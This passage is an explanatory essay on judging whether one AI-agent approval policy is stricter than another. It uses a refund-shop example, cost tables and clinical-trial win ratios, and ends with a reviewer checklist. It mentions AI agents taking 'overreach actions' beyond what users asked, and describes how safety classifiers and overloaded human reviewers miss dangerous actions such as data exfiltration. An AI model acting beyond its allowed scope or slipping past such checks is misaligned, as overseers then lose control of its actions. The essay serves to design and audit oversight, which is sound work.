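A set of rankings may be large enough to compare interventions but too small to compare shares. For example, if no two of three interventions can be compared, one ranking and its reverse disagree on every pair, so they correctly leave every pair unranked. But they cover only four of the six sets that the test on shares requires.

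### Apply hard limits first

None of this determines which policy the shop should adopt. A sensible first step is to reject any policy that breaks a *hard limit*, a condition that no benefit elsewhere can outweigh. For example, the shop may decide that a person must approve any refund to an account flagged for fraud. If even one of the ten newly allowed refunds went to such an account, the shop would reject the new policy, however many other cases it tightened. This avoids the problem with weighted scores across checks, where good results can offset a bad one.

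Engines often apply the same principle to single actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that applies its deny rules first, then lets low-risk actions run and sends the rest to a person. Claude Code's auto mode has "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

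A hard limit fails when the check that enforces it misses a violation, and an earlier version of Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. Hard limits can also be wrong for an emergency. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a gate with no exceptions can become unsafe when delay does more harm than the action. An organization should therefore set few hard limits and decide in advance who may suspend one.

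### Fix the ranking for one stated purpose

If both policies respect the hard limits, the shop can choose a single purpose and use the ranking that fits it. The 50 moves to review then count as tightenings if the purpose is to reduce unchecked payments, and as loosenings if it is to reduce the most the shop could pay at all.

The shop should choose the purpose before it runs the replay. Otherwise, whoever wants the new policy can look at both results and pick the purpose that favours it. Yan guarded against this by registering the outcomes and methods of analysis before collecting data. The registration did not say how small a difference in completed tasks would be negligible, so Yan doesn't claim that the three designs were equal on that measure. A shop that plans to report "no loss of service" should first decide how many lost refunds would still count as no loss.

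### Put a cost on each intervention

A shop with several purposes can weigh them by estimating what each intervention costs. The estimate for one refund should include expected fraud, the effect on honest customers and staff time. Suppose it comes to $10 for allow, $4 for modify, $6 for block and an unknown *r* dollars for escalate.

| Move | Refunds | Change in cost for each | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
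| Modify to escalate | 50 | *r* − 4 | 50*r* − 200 |
| Allow to block | 20 | 6 − 10 | −80 |
| Block to allow | 10 | 10 − 6 | +40 |
| All changes | 80 | | 50*r* − 240 |

The new policy is cheaper if 50*r* is below 240, so *r* must be below $4.80. At $3 per escalation, it saves $90 on these refunds, and at $6 it costs an extra $60. To choose a policy, the managers need to find out whether an escalation costs more or less than $4.80, counting the fraud that reviewers miss. They can do this by auditing past reviews, and they no longer need to agree on whether escalating is stricter than modifying.

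Costs can also matter when the ranking is clear. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages, and the second examines only the actions that the first has flagged. Using the first stage alone is therefore the stricter policy, but not obviously the better one:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, using the first stage alone does less harm overall only when a missed dangerous action is at least about 780 times as harmful as a needless block. That figure is rough because the second row is based on only 52 real actions. Anthropic says the 17% is a large improvement for someone who had switched off all permission checks, but arguably worse for someone who reviews every action carefully.

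### Why costs should vary by case

An average cost can give the wrong answer when a policy treats serious and minor cases differently. Suppose allowing a refund costs $2 if it is for up to $500 and $34 if it is larger. Averaged over all 400 refunds in the log, that is still $10. But the eight large refunds that the new policy releases now cost much more than the average:

| Move | Up to $500 | Above $500 | Total change |
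|---|---|---|---|
| Allow to block | 18 × (6 − 2) = +72 | 2 × (6 − 34) = −56 | +16 |
| Block to allow | 2 × (2 − 6) = −8 | 8 × (34 − 6) = +224 | +216 |

Adding the 50 refunds that moved to review brings the total to 50*r* + 32. The new policy costs more than the old one even if escalation is free.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses costs that depend on how serious an action is:

| The action | Cost of letting it run | Cost of escalating it |
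|---|---|---|
| Is safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

On 125 deliberately difficult actions by coding agents, the lowest-cost policy under these costs escalated almost everything. Turan notes that this result depends on the chosen figure of 50. For an action that is either safe or should be blocked, escalation has the lower expected cost whenever the chance that it should be blocked is above 2%. With a figure of 5, the threshold would be 20%, and many more actions would run. A report that relies on costs should therefore state the value at which its conclusion changes, such as the $4.80 in the shop example.

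People may also disagree about which actions are serious. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in three roles. It labeled 45 of them safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic role. Human reviewers might agree more or less than the three roles did, but either way a report should state who assigned the labels and by what rule.

The cost of a review can also depend on how many reviews there are. Suppose the shop's reviewers handle the first 25 extra refunds carefully, at a cost of $3 each, and rush the other 25, so missed fraud raises the cost to $7 each. The average cost is $5, above $4.80, so the new policy loses $10. Escalating only the first 25 and leaving the rest at the $200 cap would save $65.

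Turan models this effect with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews and then gets steadily worse. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw everything, compared with 42% when the engine escalated only 64% of actions. The reviewer is simulated and its decline is assumed, so these percentages don't show how real staff would perform. But the fall in refusals that Anthropic measured over long sessions is consistent with such a decline.

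### How clinical trials handle undecided pairs

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a treatment affects several outcomes, such as survival, time in hospital and quality of life. *Generalized pairwise comparisons of prioritized outcomes in the two-sample problem* (Buyse, 2010) proposes a method that compares every treated patient with every control patient. Researchers rank the outcomes by priority, and the first outcome on which two patients differ decides the pair. They then report the share of pairs that favour the treatment, the share that favour the control and the share left undecided.

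In *Hierarchical composite outcomes in acute ischaemic stroke with large infarct*, adding a procedure to remove the clot won 60.4% of 16,000 comparisons, lost 37.6% and tied 2.0%. Ties can be much more common. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* describes a heart-failure trial in which 75.6% of pairs were tied, mostly because both patients had survived without going to hospital. Wins exceeded losses by 1.9 percentage points, so the treatment won about 13% of pairs and lost about 11%. A reader who saw only the win-to-loss ratio, about 1.17, would not know that most pairs were tied.

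An oversight report can use the three shares too, and its comparison can be more direct. Each patient receives only one of the treatments, so researchers have to compare different people, whereas the shop can run both policies on the same refund.

The priority order in a trial serves as a full ranking and leaves no pair of patients incomparable, because the most important outcome overrides the rest. According to *Benefit-risk balance of S-1 versus UFT as adjuvant chemotherapy*, patients, doctors and regulators can each set their own order. A shop could likewise show separate results to its insurer and its finance director. The same article explains that a pair may be undecided either because the two patients had equal results or because data are missing. A policy report should list ties, missing data and incomparable cases separately.

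### The objection that a partial order leaves decisions unmade

A manager choosing between two policies may reasonably complain that "incomparable" is not an answer, since keeping the old policy is also a choice with its own drawbacks. Yan's study gives this complaint some support, because putting off a decision did not lead to a more careful one. Participants who could decide in advance chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When asked later, they approved two-thirds of the overreach actions, and participants had approved 133 of the 148 that went through. Some of them may have been happy with the extra actions, since all 31 who were asked about a call to the airport said yes.

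The complaint is a reason to choose a policy, using the limits, purposes and costs above, but not to report that choice as a measurement. Suppose the shop adopts the new policy because its insurer cares about unchecked payments. If the report gives that reason instead of just calling the policy "stricter", the shop will know to revisit the choice when it changes insurer.

The shop could also adopt only part of the change. It could adopt the 20 tightenings now, drop the 10 loosenings, and test the 50 moves to review on a few weeks of refunds. This works only if separate rules produced the changes, and the shop should replay the reduced version, because removing one rule can alter what others do. For refunds where both limits matter, it could use cap and hold, though customers would then wait for a smaller refund.

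### A checklist for someone else's comparison

1. **What does "stricter" refer to?** Look for a stated purpose, such as fewer unchecked payments. If there is none, treat the word as undefined.
2. **Where do modify and escalate rank, and why?** Reverse their order and see whether the conclusion survives.
3. **Is there a full transition table?** The stricter, looser, incomparable and unchanged cases should add up to the total.
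4. **Did both policies judge the same requests?** If only shares are available, check every upper set, and remember that a pass says nothing about individual cases.
5. **Which actions newly run with no person involved?** Ask to read them, even if there are only a few.
6. **How many reviews does the change add, and who will do them?** Ask how often those reviewers catch a request that they should refuse.
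7. **What can people no longer get done?** A count of blocked actions doesn't answer this.
8. **Are the results split by seriousness?** Find out who assigned the labels.
9. **Did the limits, lists and thresholds behind each label stay the same?** Two policies can both return "modify" with different caps.
10. **Does the conclusion depend on scores or costs?** Ask for the value at which it would reverse.
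11. **Does "no difference" mean equal, incomparable or unknown?** Ask how large a difference the comparison could have missed.
12. **When did the authors choose their measure?** If they chose it after seeing the results, ask for the results on the measures they rejected.
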